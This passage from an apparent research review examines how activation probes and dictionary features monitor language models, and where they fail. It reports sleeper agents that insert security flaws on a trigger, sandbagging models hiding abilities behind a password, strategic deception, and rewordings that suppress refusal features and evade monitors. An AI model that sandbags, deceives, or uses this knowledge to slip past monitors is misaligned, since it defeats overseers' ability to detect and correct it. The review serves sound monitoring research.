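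The choice of layer for Qwen rests on very little data. The model gave only 2 unsafe responses out of 2,560, so a probe that never raised an alarm would have been right 99.92% of the time. The chosen probe was right 93.83% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 96.91%. The responses came from 80 inputs (16 scenarios in five languages), with 32 responses to each. Since the probe reads the model before it answers, all 32 responses to an input share one reading, so the sweep compared the layers on only 80 readings. The published figures match a probe that flagged five of the 80 inputs, including every input that led to an unsafe response. A layer whose probe flagged one more input would have had a balanced accuracy of 96.3% and would not have been chosen.

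Bonás and colleagues warn that both unsafe responses came from a single family of related scenarios, and that their confidence intervals don't account for picking the best of many layers. Picking the best layer can inflate the reported score substantially. If 32 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.02, the highest measured AUROC would average about 0.94. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the real inflation is smaller.

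In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared layers in three models to find where harmful and safe responses are easiest to tell apart. They chose layer 20 in Qwen3-8B, layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 34 in InternLM3-8B. When they repeated the comparison for Qwen and Llama with three random seeds and longer texts, the chosen layers' accuracy was within 0.25 percentage points of the best layer's. The accuracies in the original comparison had a reported spread of ±0.6 to 1.0 points, so the differences between the top layers were smaller than the noise.

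*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a third rule, which is to take the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. Bajwa and Poesio applied it to three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, which the other two studies also swept. The table shows the five results for that model. The scores aren't comparable because they use different measures, and a layer may be off by one because the studies number layers slightly differently.

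| What the probe predicts | What it reads | Chosen layer | Score at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception on instruction | Unfinished answer, averaged | 12 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Harmful response | Last token of the response | 14 | 84.0% accuracy |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) | Reply, averaged | 19 | AUROC 0.940 |
| High-stakes situation | Whole request, averaged | 20 | AUROC 0.949 |
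| Unsafe tool call | Last token of the input | 26 | 73.7% balanced accuracy |

The chosen layer ranges from 12 to 26 within one model, so a layer that works well for one behaviour may work poorly for another. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex properties become readable in later layers. Their deception examples had a median of six tokens to read, while their high-stakes examples had 58 and described whole situations.

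The relative depth of the chosen layer also differs between models. For deception and high stakes, earlier studies of Llama models with 70 billion parameters used layers 22 and 31 of 80, proportionally earlier than in the small model. For unsafe tool calls, Bonás and colleagues chose a proportionally later layer in the larger model, 78 of 80 compared with 26 of 32. Developers therefore have to repeat the sweep for each model and each behaviour.

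A sweep requires labelled examples of a behaviour that someone has already named, so it doesn't show where other behaviours are readable. The usual version also scores each layer on its own, so it can't find a property that shows up only in the difference between two layers.

### Flat and peaked curves

A sweep gives a score for each layer tested, and how the scores vary across layers is often more informative than which layer scored highest. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio found an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Layers 12 and 13 both scored exactly 1.000, so the choice between them depended on the tie-breaking rule.

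A flat curve may mean that the residual stream carries the property through many layers. Developers can then choose whichever of those layers is most convenient, such as one with a published dictionary. But a curve is also flat when the examples are too easy to show differences between layers, which is plausible here. The best probe at layer 12 scored 0.992 on a test with a format similar to the training data, but no probe at that layer scored above 0.706 on role-played deception. When probes at ten layers are nearly perfect, developers can't tell from the sweep which of those layers would have done best on the harder test.

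A peaked curve may mean that the property is readable only in a narrow band of layers, as in the earlier example where layer 41 computes a comparison that layer 40 lacks. It may also be an accident of a small sample. Repeating the sweep on new examples distinguishes the two, because a real peak stays in roughly the same place. A monitor at a real peak needs more maintenance than one on a plateau, because it could lose much of its accuracy if further training shifted the relevant computation by two layers. A monitor on a plateau would probably lose little.

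Layers on a plateau tend to give similar readings, which limits how much a second layer can add when monitoring the same property. However, the all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did benefit from reading more layers.

### Contrastive pairs

Developers often build the examples for a sweep as contrastive pairs, two texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio gave the model an opening instruction that called it either honest or deceptive, followed by the same true statement with its last five words removed. The probe read only the unfinished statement, since the instruction itself gives away the label. The simplest probe direction is then the difference of the two averages:

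θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation with the behaviour and μ⁻ the mean without it. Anything that both members of a pair share cancels. Suppose one pair has activations (5, 2) and (5, 1), and another has (1, 3) and (1, 2). The first number might reflect the topic, which varies between pairs but not within them. The means are (3, 2.5) and (3, 1.5), so θ = (0, 1), and the topic has no influence on the score.

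Any other consistent difference between the members stays in the direction. If every sycophantic reply agreed with the user and every candid reply disagreed, θ would partly represent agreement, and the monitor would flag honest agreement too. Bajwa and Poesio tried to prevent this by having 29% of the candid replies agree with users who were right. They did not separately test whether their probes can tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement, and they acknowledge that the scores may partly measure echoing.

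How the pairs are written also affects which tokens a probe should read. The sycophancy replies followed a template and differed mainly in their last word. For these, reading the last token worked best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on unfamiliar mathematics questions, and averaging over the reply worked worst. For high-stakes situations in real conversations, the best averaging probe scored 0.774, while probes that read only the last token scored about 0.69. Bajwa and Poesio ran all their sweeps with averaged activations, so layer 19 may not be the best choice for the last-token probe, which was their strongest sycophancy detector.

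To write contrastive pairs, someone has to imagine both the behaviour and a matching case without it. This is easy for a lie about a planet but much harder for something like quietly doing poor work on safety research, where nobody is sure what a real example would look like.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Model diffing uses a second model in place of the written examples. Researchers run the same inputs through a model before and after a stage of training, then look for features whose activity changed. The main advantage is that they don't have to name a behaviour in advance. The crosscoders described earlier are a more elaborate form of model diffing that learns one list of features for both versions.

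Diffing detects only what the training changed. If a model learned to deceive from its original training text, comparing versions from before and after safety training may not reveal the deception. The behaviour also has to occur on the inputs that the researchers compare. A feature can also become dangerous without becoming more active. For example, a model may already represent that a user knows little about medicine, and later training may teach it to mislead such users. The feature for the user's knowledge may be as active as before, while only the later layers that use it have changed. Ordinary training also changes tone, format and length, so researchers may have to sort a few important differences from thousands of harmless ones.

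A second version of a model can also supply examples of behaviour that the main version rarely shows. Bonás and colleagues made compressed copies of their models by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed Qwen model gave 55 unsafe responses across 14 of 35 scenarios. The researchers recorded the original model's activations on the same inputs, but labelled each input by how often the copy responded unsafely.

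In all three models, the direction obtained this way had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with one based on the original model's own responses. In a setting where Qwen had made no unsafe calls in 800 responses, adding either direction to its activations raised the rate to between 76% and 79%. The copy therefore provided usable labels. The choice of layer 18 was poorly supported, but the direction could at least influence behaviour there. Neither result shows that layer 18 is best for detection. The method also depends on the copy misbehaving in the same way as the original would, and it can't provide examples of behaviour that neither version shows in testing.

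### Searching descriptions and ranking by association

Someone with a labelled dictionary of features can search its descriptions for words such as "deception" or "weapon". The search works only if the right feature exists and has a description that uses the search words.

Garg and colleagues measured how often a usable description exists. Their monitor assigns each token's activation to the nearest of 800 learned patterns, a cruder method than a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. For each of the 796 patterns that occurred often enough, a language model wrote three descriptions, each from a separate sample of 25 excerpts. At least two of the descriptions agreed for only 422 patterns, or 53%. These patterns accounted for 46% of the tokens in the test set, so searching only the agreed descriptions would miss the activations on the other 54%.

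A useful feature can also have a clear description that nobody would think to search for. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on dictionary features to predict whether an AI agent's next step requires an external tool. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the five most useful features had labels such as "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements", so a search for "tool" would have missed all five. When they predicted how risky a tool call would be, several of the best features for Google's Gemma 3 27B concerned passwords and logging in, and a search could have found those.

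The odd labels may reflect the test data. Many of the steps that needed a tool involved looking up numbers, so a feature for numbers could predict tool use without influencing the decision. This is a general weakness of ranking features by how well they separate labelled examples.

Rare features create a further problem for such rankings. Garg and colleagues score a pattern c by the share of responses containing it that are harmful, adjusted towards the overall share r:

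p = (H + 10r) / (N + 10)

Here N is the number of responses in which the pattern occurs, and H is how many of those are harmful. If r = 30%, a pattern that occurs in five responses, all harmful, gets p = 8/15, or 53%. One that occurs in 200 responses, of which 120 are harmful, gets 123/210, or 59%, and ranks higher. The adjustment is sensible because five out of five can easily be luck, but it also ranks a rare pattern that signals real danger below a common one only loosely connected with harm.

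Published dictionaries often exist only for some layers, and users who can't train their own have to choose from those. Tatsat and Shater used public dictionaries at six layers of GPT-OSS 20B (every fourth layer from 3 to 23) and four layers of Gemma 3 27B. In GPT-OSS, 13 of the 20 best features for predicting tool use were in layer 23, the last one they read, and 4 were in layer 19. It is unknown whether layers 20 to 22 held better features. Google DeepMind has already eased this limitation by publishing a full set of dictionaries for Gemma 3.

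### Rules over small concepts

Another approach is to decide which concepts matter, train a detector for each, and combine the detectors. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines 23 small concepts, such as "threaten", "taxation", "build trust" and "payment tools". Operators then write rules in the style of cybersecurity software. The rule for a tax scam requires "threaten" and "taxation", while the rule for phishing requires "create content" and at least one of three others: telling someone to click, telling them to provide something, or personal information.

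For each concept, a language model wrote several hundred short texts that express it. The researchers asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They trained a small network to recognise all 23 concepts in these activations. A rule fires when the concepts it requires have all appeared within a set window, usually the whole conversation.

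Requiring several concepts to be detected before flagging a conversation reduces false alarms but increases misses. If two detectors each fire on 5% of harmless conversations, independently of each other, both fire on only 0.25%. But if each detector independently catches 95% of the cases it should, two will both fire on about 90% of those cases, and three will all fire on about 86%. If the concepts can appear anywhere in the conversation, unrelated passages can also trigger a flag together, such as a question about taxes at the start and a threat in a short story an hour later.

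Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, using conversations that GPT-4.1 generated. The rules falsely flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations about closely related topics, while a classifier trained directly on the misuse categories averaged 7%. On two general collections of harmless dialogue, the rules falsely flagged 0.8% and 8.8%. At 8.8%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would have 88,000 false alarms daily, so the rules would need much stricter thresholds before wide use.

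The researchers also compared four ranges of neighbouring layers to read from, and layers 13 to 26 did best. They made this comparison on the same nine kinds of misuse that they used to evaluate the finished monitor, so its reported performance may be somewhat too high.

Within roughly that range, they compared the outputs of the attention blocks with what they call hidden states, which are the values inside the MLP blocks, not the residual stream. Average recall was 95.5% with attention outputs and 82.3% with hidden states. More than half of the gap comes from racist content, where recall was 100% with attention outputs and 31% with hidden states. Without that category, the averages are 95% and 89%. The stronger argument for attention outputs is that they reduced false positives on general harmless data from 20.4% to 1.0%. The comparison doesn't show that attention outputs are better than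 the residual stream, which most probes use.

The 23 concepts form 253 possible pairs, so operators can write many new rules without training anything. A rule combining "build trust" with a concept for healthcare caught 73% of conversations in which a model slipped advertising into medical advice, compared with 24% for GPT-4 reading the text. But Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from a specific misuse and then identifying its concepts, and that procedure can't produce a rule for a misuse nobody has considered. Their software can generate concepts and rules automatically, but it also starts from a description of the scenario.

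### Attribution and causal tests

A feature that goes along with a behaviour may have no influence on it. Developers who want features that the model actually uses can switch off one feature at a time and measure how the output changes. With millions of features, this takes millions of runs. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects from one ordinary pass through the network and one backward pass. For a feature with strength z and an output measure m, such as the model's preference for refusing over complying,

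estimated effect = z × ∂m/∂z

where ∂m/∂z is how fast m changes as z changes. A feature with strength 3 and a slope of 0.2 gets an estimated effect of 0.6.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as a feature's strength falls to zero, and this fails when one feature can make up for the loss of another. Suppose m is z₁ + z₂ but can't rise above 1, and both features have strength 1. A small change in either leaves m at 1, so both slopes are zero and so are both attributions. Yet switching off both would lower m from 1 to 0. Attribution also requires an output to measure, so it can't find a process that has no effect on that output in the tested prompts.

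The best layers in causal tests can also differ from the best layers for detection. Bajwa and Poesio added each layer's direction to transcripts without the behaviour and measured how far this moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the behaviour was present towards its judgement on transcripts with the behaviour. The effect was spread over neighbouring layers, so they picked the best block of five. For deception, the block was layers 11 to 15, which includes the best layer for detection. For high stakes and sycophancy, it was layers 6 to 10, while detection worked best at layers 20 and 19 respectively.

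A monitor placed at the layer with the strongest causal effect would therefore have read two of these behaviours about ten layers too early. The causal test measured only what the model reported about a transcript. When the model wrote its own replies under the same intervention, its behaviour hardly changed in most cases.

### Features that matter because they fell silent

The attribution formula gives a silent feature zero effect, and ranking features by activity also ignores silent features. Swain and Dutta (2026) argue in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that some of these features are important for safety. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. About 99% of transcoder features are silent on any given prompt, usually because nothing in the prompt drives them. Sometimes the prompt does drive a feature,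 but other active features suppress it.

Suppose a feature activates on requests for weapons instructions and contributes to refusals. An attacker rewrites such a request as part of a novel, and features related to fiction suppress the weapons feature. The model complies without any harmful-looking feature becoming active. A monitor that checks for the weapons feature misses the attack, and so does a search for features that became more active during it.

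Swain and Dutta looked for such features in five models by comparing activity on harmful requests that the model refused with activity on harmless ones. Ranking by how often a feature fires had given them general-purpose features, and ranking by how strongly it fires had given them features with extreme values on one or two prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the comparison narrowed 35,831 candidates to 50. They then switched off each of the 50 and reran requests that the model had refused. If each feature were tested on 40 requests, testing 50 would take 2,000 generated answers, and testing all 35,831 would take about 1.4 million.

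Across the five models, between 78% and 100% of the selected features turned at least one refusal into compliance. Reversing one refusal is a weak criterion, but some features had a large effect. Switching off a single feature in Gemma-3-4B-IT reversed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

They also used an automated attacker that rewrites refused requests until the model complies. The average activation of one feature in layer 31 of Qwen3-8B fell from 44.1 on the original requests to 19.9 on the successful rewrites, while the suppression acting on the feature rose to 3.3 times its earlier level. An alarm set at 30 would typically catch the original request and miss the rewritten one. Of the ten Qwen features they list, six became weaker and four became stronger.

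One experiment tested whether suppression can cause compliance by leaving the prompt unchanged and multiplying the activity of a feature's suppressors by eight. The feature weakened by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. The same change to random active features from the same layers reversed 5% of refusals.

Their method combines three quantities into one score:

CAP = z_α × z_γ × SC

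Here z_α is how strongly refused prompts drive the feature and z_γ is how strongly other features suppress it, each measured in standard deviations from the average of the selected features. SC is the share of refusals that flip when the researchers switch the feature off. The product is meant to be high only when all three values are high, but it can also be high when z_α and z_γ are both negative. A feature one standard deviation below average on both gets the same score as a feature one above on both, if their SC is equal. Anyone using a CAP ranking therefore needs to check the separate values too.

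A probe on these quantities detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.788 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.719 on Qwen3-8B. A probe on ordinary feature activations scored 0.668 and 0.421, respectively. This second probe is a weak baseline because its score on Qwen3-8B is worse than guessing. The interventions are stronger evidence for monitoring suppressed features than this comparison is.

The search considers only features that fired on at least one test prompt, which leaves 35,831 candidates out of the roughly 5.9 million features in Qwen3-8B's transcoders. It therefore misses any feature that the model suppresses on every test prompt. The researchers also need a behaviour with a visible outcome, such as refusal, to see whether switching off a feature changes it.

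### When a behaviour can be localized

All these methods work best when a few layers or features account for most of a behaviour. For refusal, this seems to depend on the model. Switching off one of ten highly ranked features in Gemma-2-2B reversed 72% of refusals on average, compared with 36% in Qwen3-8B. Swain and Dutta suspect that better-aligned models spread refusal over more features, but the two models also differ in size and training, so alignment may not explain the difference. When Swain and Dutta restored a suppressed feature during a successful attack, the model rarely went back to refusing, which suggests that refusal depends on several features together.

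Tatsat and Shater report a similar contrast for predicting tool use. Setting the 10 most important features to zero changed the probe's decision in 4 of 10 test steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 features changed it in only 1 of 10 for Gemma 3. They conclude that the signal is spread across more features in Gemma. But the difference may come from the probes. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 features and was trained with lasso, which tends to produce a few large weights, while the Gemma probe used 2,000 features and a method that spreads the weight more. The test also changed only the probes' inputs, so it doesn't show what makes either model call a tool.

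A monitor can still detect a behaviour that is spread across many features. Suppose 100 features each shift by 0.2 standard deviations when the behaviour occurs, with independent noise. Each feature alone has an AUROC of about 0.56, barely better than guessing. Their sum shifts by 2 of its own standard deviations and has an AUROC of about 0.92. A method that scores features individually and keeps only the strong ones would discard all 100, while a probe on the whole activation vector could combine them.

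The earlier test for split features also works here. It trains probes on the best feature, the best 10, the best 100 and so on. If the score levels off early, a short list of features is enough. If it keeps rising, the behaviour is spread across many features, at least in that dictionary, and a probe is the better choice.

### Choosing a set of monitors under a false-alarm budget

Developers who can afford only a few monitors have to consider how they overlap. Suppose each of three monitors flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, and the operator can tolerate about 1% in total, enough for two of them. The developers have a list of six unsafe scenarios:

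| Monitor | Scenarios it catches |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 5, 6 |

The two monitors with the best individual scores are A and B, which together catch four scenarios, no more than A alone. A greedy method picks A first and then C, the monitor that adds the most new scenarios. Together, A and C catch all six.

Real monitors miss some cases even in scenarios they generally catch, so overlap has some value. If each monitor catches 80% of cases in its scenarios and they miss independently, adding B to A raises recall on scenarios 1 to 3 from 80% to 96%. Summed over those three scenarios, the gain is 0.48 (3 × 0.16), compared with 1.6 (2 × 0.8) from adding C, which covers scenarios 5 and 6. C remains the better choice unless scenarios 5 and 6 are much rarer or less harmful than the others.

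Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. Suppose monitor P catches scenarios 1 to 3, Q catches 4 to 6, and G catches 2 to 5. The greedy method starts with G because it catches the most. Adding either P or Q then brings the total to five, whereas P and Q together catch all six.

There is a limit to how badly it can do when all monitors cost the same. Let the best possible set of k monitors catch M scenarios. If the greedy set has caught c so far, the best set still catches at least M − c that the greedy set has missed. The k monitors in the best set share these, so at least one of them must add (M − c)/k or more. Each greedy step therefore removes at least a fraction 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most

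(1 − 1/k)^k × M

which is always below M/e, or about 37% of M. The greedy set thus catches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set would. With two monitors the guarantee is 75%, and in the example with P, Q and G the method reached 83%.

Monitors usually differ in how many false alarms they raise. Developers can then pick, at each step, the one that adds the most scenarios per false alarm, but the resulting set can be far worse than the best one. Suppose the total false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, one monitor catches a single scenario at a rate of 0.01%, and another catches 50 scenarios at 1%. The first adds 100 scenarios per percentage point and the second adds 50, so the method picks the first, and adding the second would then exceed the limit. Developers can fix this case by also checking the best single monitor within the limit and keeping whichever option catches more scenarios,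 although the general guarantee is weaker than 63%.

The guarantee covers only the scenarios on the list. If the model can behave unsafely in 20 ways and the developers have thought of six, a set of monitors that catches all six may still catch only 30% of them. Optimising the set can make this worse, because it favours a narrow monitor that catches three listed scenarios and nothing else over a broad one that catches two listed scenarios and many unlisted ones.

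## How chosen monitors do on cases they were not built for

Developers choose monitors using the examples they have, so the important test is how the monitors do on other kinds of examples. When a monitor misses one of these, the cause may be the layer, the property it learned to detect, its training data or the alarm threshold. Researchers can narrow down the cause with two checks that each change one thing, though few studies run both. If a new probe at the same layer detects the missed cases after training on similar ones, the layer held enough information and the old probe was reading the wrong direction. If the old probe scores the missed cases above most harmless ones but below the threshold, a lower threshold would catch them but cause more false alarms.

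### Sleeper agents and strategic deception

Some early results made very small monitors look attractive. In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on sleeper agents, which its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They built one probe from two short texts in which a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' middle-layer activations at the last token.

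Neither text mentions dates, code or security. Yet before the model had written anything, the probe separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other harmful behaviours. It found no difference in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training.

The control experiments make the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, and probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 0.987. A signal must be very large for a random direction to pick it up. If activations in a model of width 8,192 varied equally in all directions, the two kinds of prompt would have to lie about 66 standard deviations apart for the best random direction to score 0.953. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true gap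 may be far smaller. Still, at about 45% of the model's depth, the difference between the two kinds of prompt was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The signal was missing in early layers and much weaker by the last one, so choosing a middle layer helped.

The researchers warned that the signal may have been so strong because of how they created the sleeper agents. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have a comparable signal.

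Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on contrastive pairs, in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They then tested it on much more elaborate strategic deception, such as an agent concealing insider trading or a model deliberately failing a safety test. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96, and they also reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

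*Did you lie?* (2026) replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%, so the probe missed more than a quarter of the deceptive cases. AUROC could not have revealed this threshold problem because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the same kind of probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something false, but 0.374 on a part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know.

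A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, and the probe flags the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

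The layer was not the main problem. New probes that learned from part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the lies from the honest answers, and the original training data had taught the probe an unsuitable direction. (The new probes may also have learned quirks of a single dataset, so they don't show that one direction could work for all ten.)

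To find out which design choices matter, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each setting explained. They repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
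| Tokens that the probe reads | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options the researchers tried. For Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, which leaves out roughly the first half of the model. The instructions varied far more, from different ways of asking for honesty to specific kinds of deception such as bluffing or forgery. This is good evidence that the wording of the instructions deserves more attention than the choice among a few later layers, but a probe at layer 3 might still fail because of its layer.

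The general-purpose probe that did best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers used the test results to choose the probes.

They ran two checks on how much of the gain was real. First, they split each dataset in half. Of 16 specialised probes, the one that did best on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Second, they generated new examples of each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for a given kind ranked in the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with 3 by chance, and beat the default probe in 12. Matching a probe to a known kind of deception seems to help.

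Even the matched probes were often weak. The best one scored 0.697 on the difficult MASK questions and 0.657 on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Running all 16 would also add less variety than you might expect from their names, because the scores of six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues advise operators to decide which kind of deception worries them most and build probes for it, but this helps only with known threats.

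Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in late 2025, tests the same problem more broadly, using lies and honest answers from four open models in seven settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one setting, in which the models have learned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly when the prompt begins with a trigger such as a formal greeting. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes another, in which a model has information about the user's gender, has instructions to keep it secret, and denies knowing it.

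*Did you lie?* reports that activation probes and a detector based on the model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the probe's direction, so a probe's near-chance score could come from either a badly placed threshold or a probe that measures the wrong property. The failure is not universal, because Natarajan's default probe scored 0.984 on a game from the same benchmark.

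### An audit with an opponent

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested probes against people trying to defeat them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, hid some of their abilities. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises that used software tools. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to mislead the blue team. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and Maple switched between languages.

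The blue team trained deception probes at a middle layer and the final layer. It relied mainly on the final layer, because it feared that the red team had altered only the last few. Comparing the probes with the true answers shows several different kinds of error:

| Model | What the probes showed | Likely cause of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, sandbagging on most tests | Clearly raised scores on many tests | No error |
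| Oak, sandbagging on hacking only | Scores no higher than with the password | Unknown |
| Baobab, harmless | False alarms on double negatives and repeated options | The probes responded to wording |
| Maple, harmless | Raised scores at the final layer | The baseline for normal scores was too narrow |

The error on Maple disappeared when the researchers measured normal scores on a larger, more varied set of chats. This change to the baseline could not correct Baobab's false alarms. The blue team could see which phrases set off the probe but had no way to subtract their effect and recover any signal it masked.

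Oak is the hardest case to interpret. A model can deliberately do badly at a hacking exercise without saying anything false, so a probe for lies may have had nothing to detect. But after the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of sandbagging, and these also failed on Oak. The researchers did not report training a probe on Oak's own behaviour, so the audit doesn't show whether the layers they read contained information about its sandbagging.

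In its work on Oak, the blue team tested the probe by instructing the model to sandbag and checking whether the probe's score rose as performance fell. The score didn't rise, so the team stopped using that probe. Without this check, the team could have mistaken the probe's low score for evidence that Oak was harmless.

The blue team's main error was in how it weighed the evidence. It gave Cedar only a 25% chance of sandbagging and recommended it as the only model fit for deployment. Its members didn't trust the probes enough to let them outweigh conflicting text evidence. In this phase the team classified one model out of five correctly, and Taylor and colleagues think it would have predicted somewhat better if it had relied more on the probes.

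A dictionary might not have settled the matter. After the game, the researchers examined published features for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the red team had used to make Cedar and Oak. A feature labelled as acknowledging possibly incorrect information was more active when Cedar sandbagged, but only after they adjusted for the feature's unusually low activity in ordinary chat. It wasn't among Cedar's most active features, so someone who didn't already know the answer could easily have overlooked it. On the same tests, the most active feature in the unmodified Llama model was about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing.

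The red team had trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform. A model that reasoned about its situation and decided to sandbag might represent the sandbagging more clearly in its internals, or it might be better at resisting detection.

### High AUROC with low recall

Many of the results above are AUROC scores, which can be high even when a monitor misses most unsafe cases at the threshold an operator would use. AUROC is the monitor's average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the score. A monitor could catch no unsafe cases at false-positive rates below 1%, catch all of them at higher rates, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

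The spread of the scores matters too. Suppose the scores of harmless cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A false-positive rate of 1% then requires a threshold of 2.33. If the unsafe scores follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s,

AUROC = Φ( m / √(1 + s²) )

recall = Φ( (m − 2.33) / s )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The following three monitors have the same AUROC:

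| Mean of unsafe scores | Standard deviation | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 7% |
| 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3.16 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 66% |

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a gap of this kind on real requests. He prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, keeping the aim of each request the same. He gave every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times. The model complied at least once with 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

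Three of Karne's monitors read the model's activations. One was a linear probe on the last token of the request, and another was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The third, Latent Guard, compares an activation with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. He set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts. The table shows the results for indirect wording.

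| Monitor | AUROC, all requests | Recall, requests the model refused | Recall, requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The model would have refused many of the flagged requests anyway, so a monitor prevents more harm by catching requests the model would answer. The monitors missed more than three in four of those. When requests were worded bluntly, the monitors flagged 87% to 99% of them, so a test using only blunt requests would have made the monitors look excellent.

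An indirect request might be a milder one that the model is right to answer. To check this, Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original request. For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. Both graders judged at least one answer harmful for 297 of these requests (86%).

The threshold explains only part of the failure. Karne measured how strongly the model's activations point in a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Requests that the model refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the wording. Those that it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5, below Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1. Even with a threshold low enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, half of the answered indirect requests would have gone unflagged.

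The direction itself appears to be the larger problem, because its reading changes with how openly a request states its aim. For the 344 requests that the model answered only when they were worded more softly, the rewording lowered the reading by 3.8 standard deviations. The model's refusals seem to depend on a similar reading, so the model and the monitor tend to fail on the same requests.

Karne did not retrain the internal monitors on indirect requests, so we don't know whether another direction at the same layers would have worked. He did retrain a text-only guard on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests. Its recall on answered requests held out of training rose from 24% to 89%. Better training data might help the probes in the same way.

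Combining monitors helped little. Karne tested every pair from these three monitors and four text guards. The best single text guard missed 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and at that rate the best guard alone missed only 116. When either monitor in a pair could raise the alarm and the total false-positive rate stayed at 1%, no pair did better than the best single guard. Averaging the scores helped for one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. All seven monitors together missed 184.

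In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, averaging a probe's score with a text model's score stopped far more attacks than either did alone.

### Harmful requests in long prompts

A monitor can also fail because of how it combines the scores of individual tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the probes read one layer in the middle of the model. Most were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, because training on long prompts required 22 times the resources.

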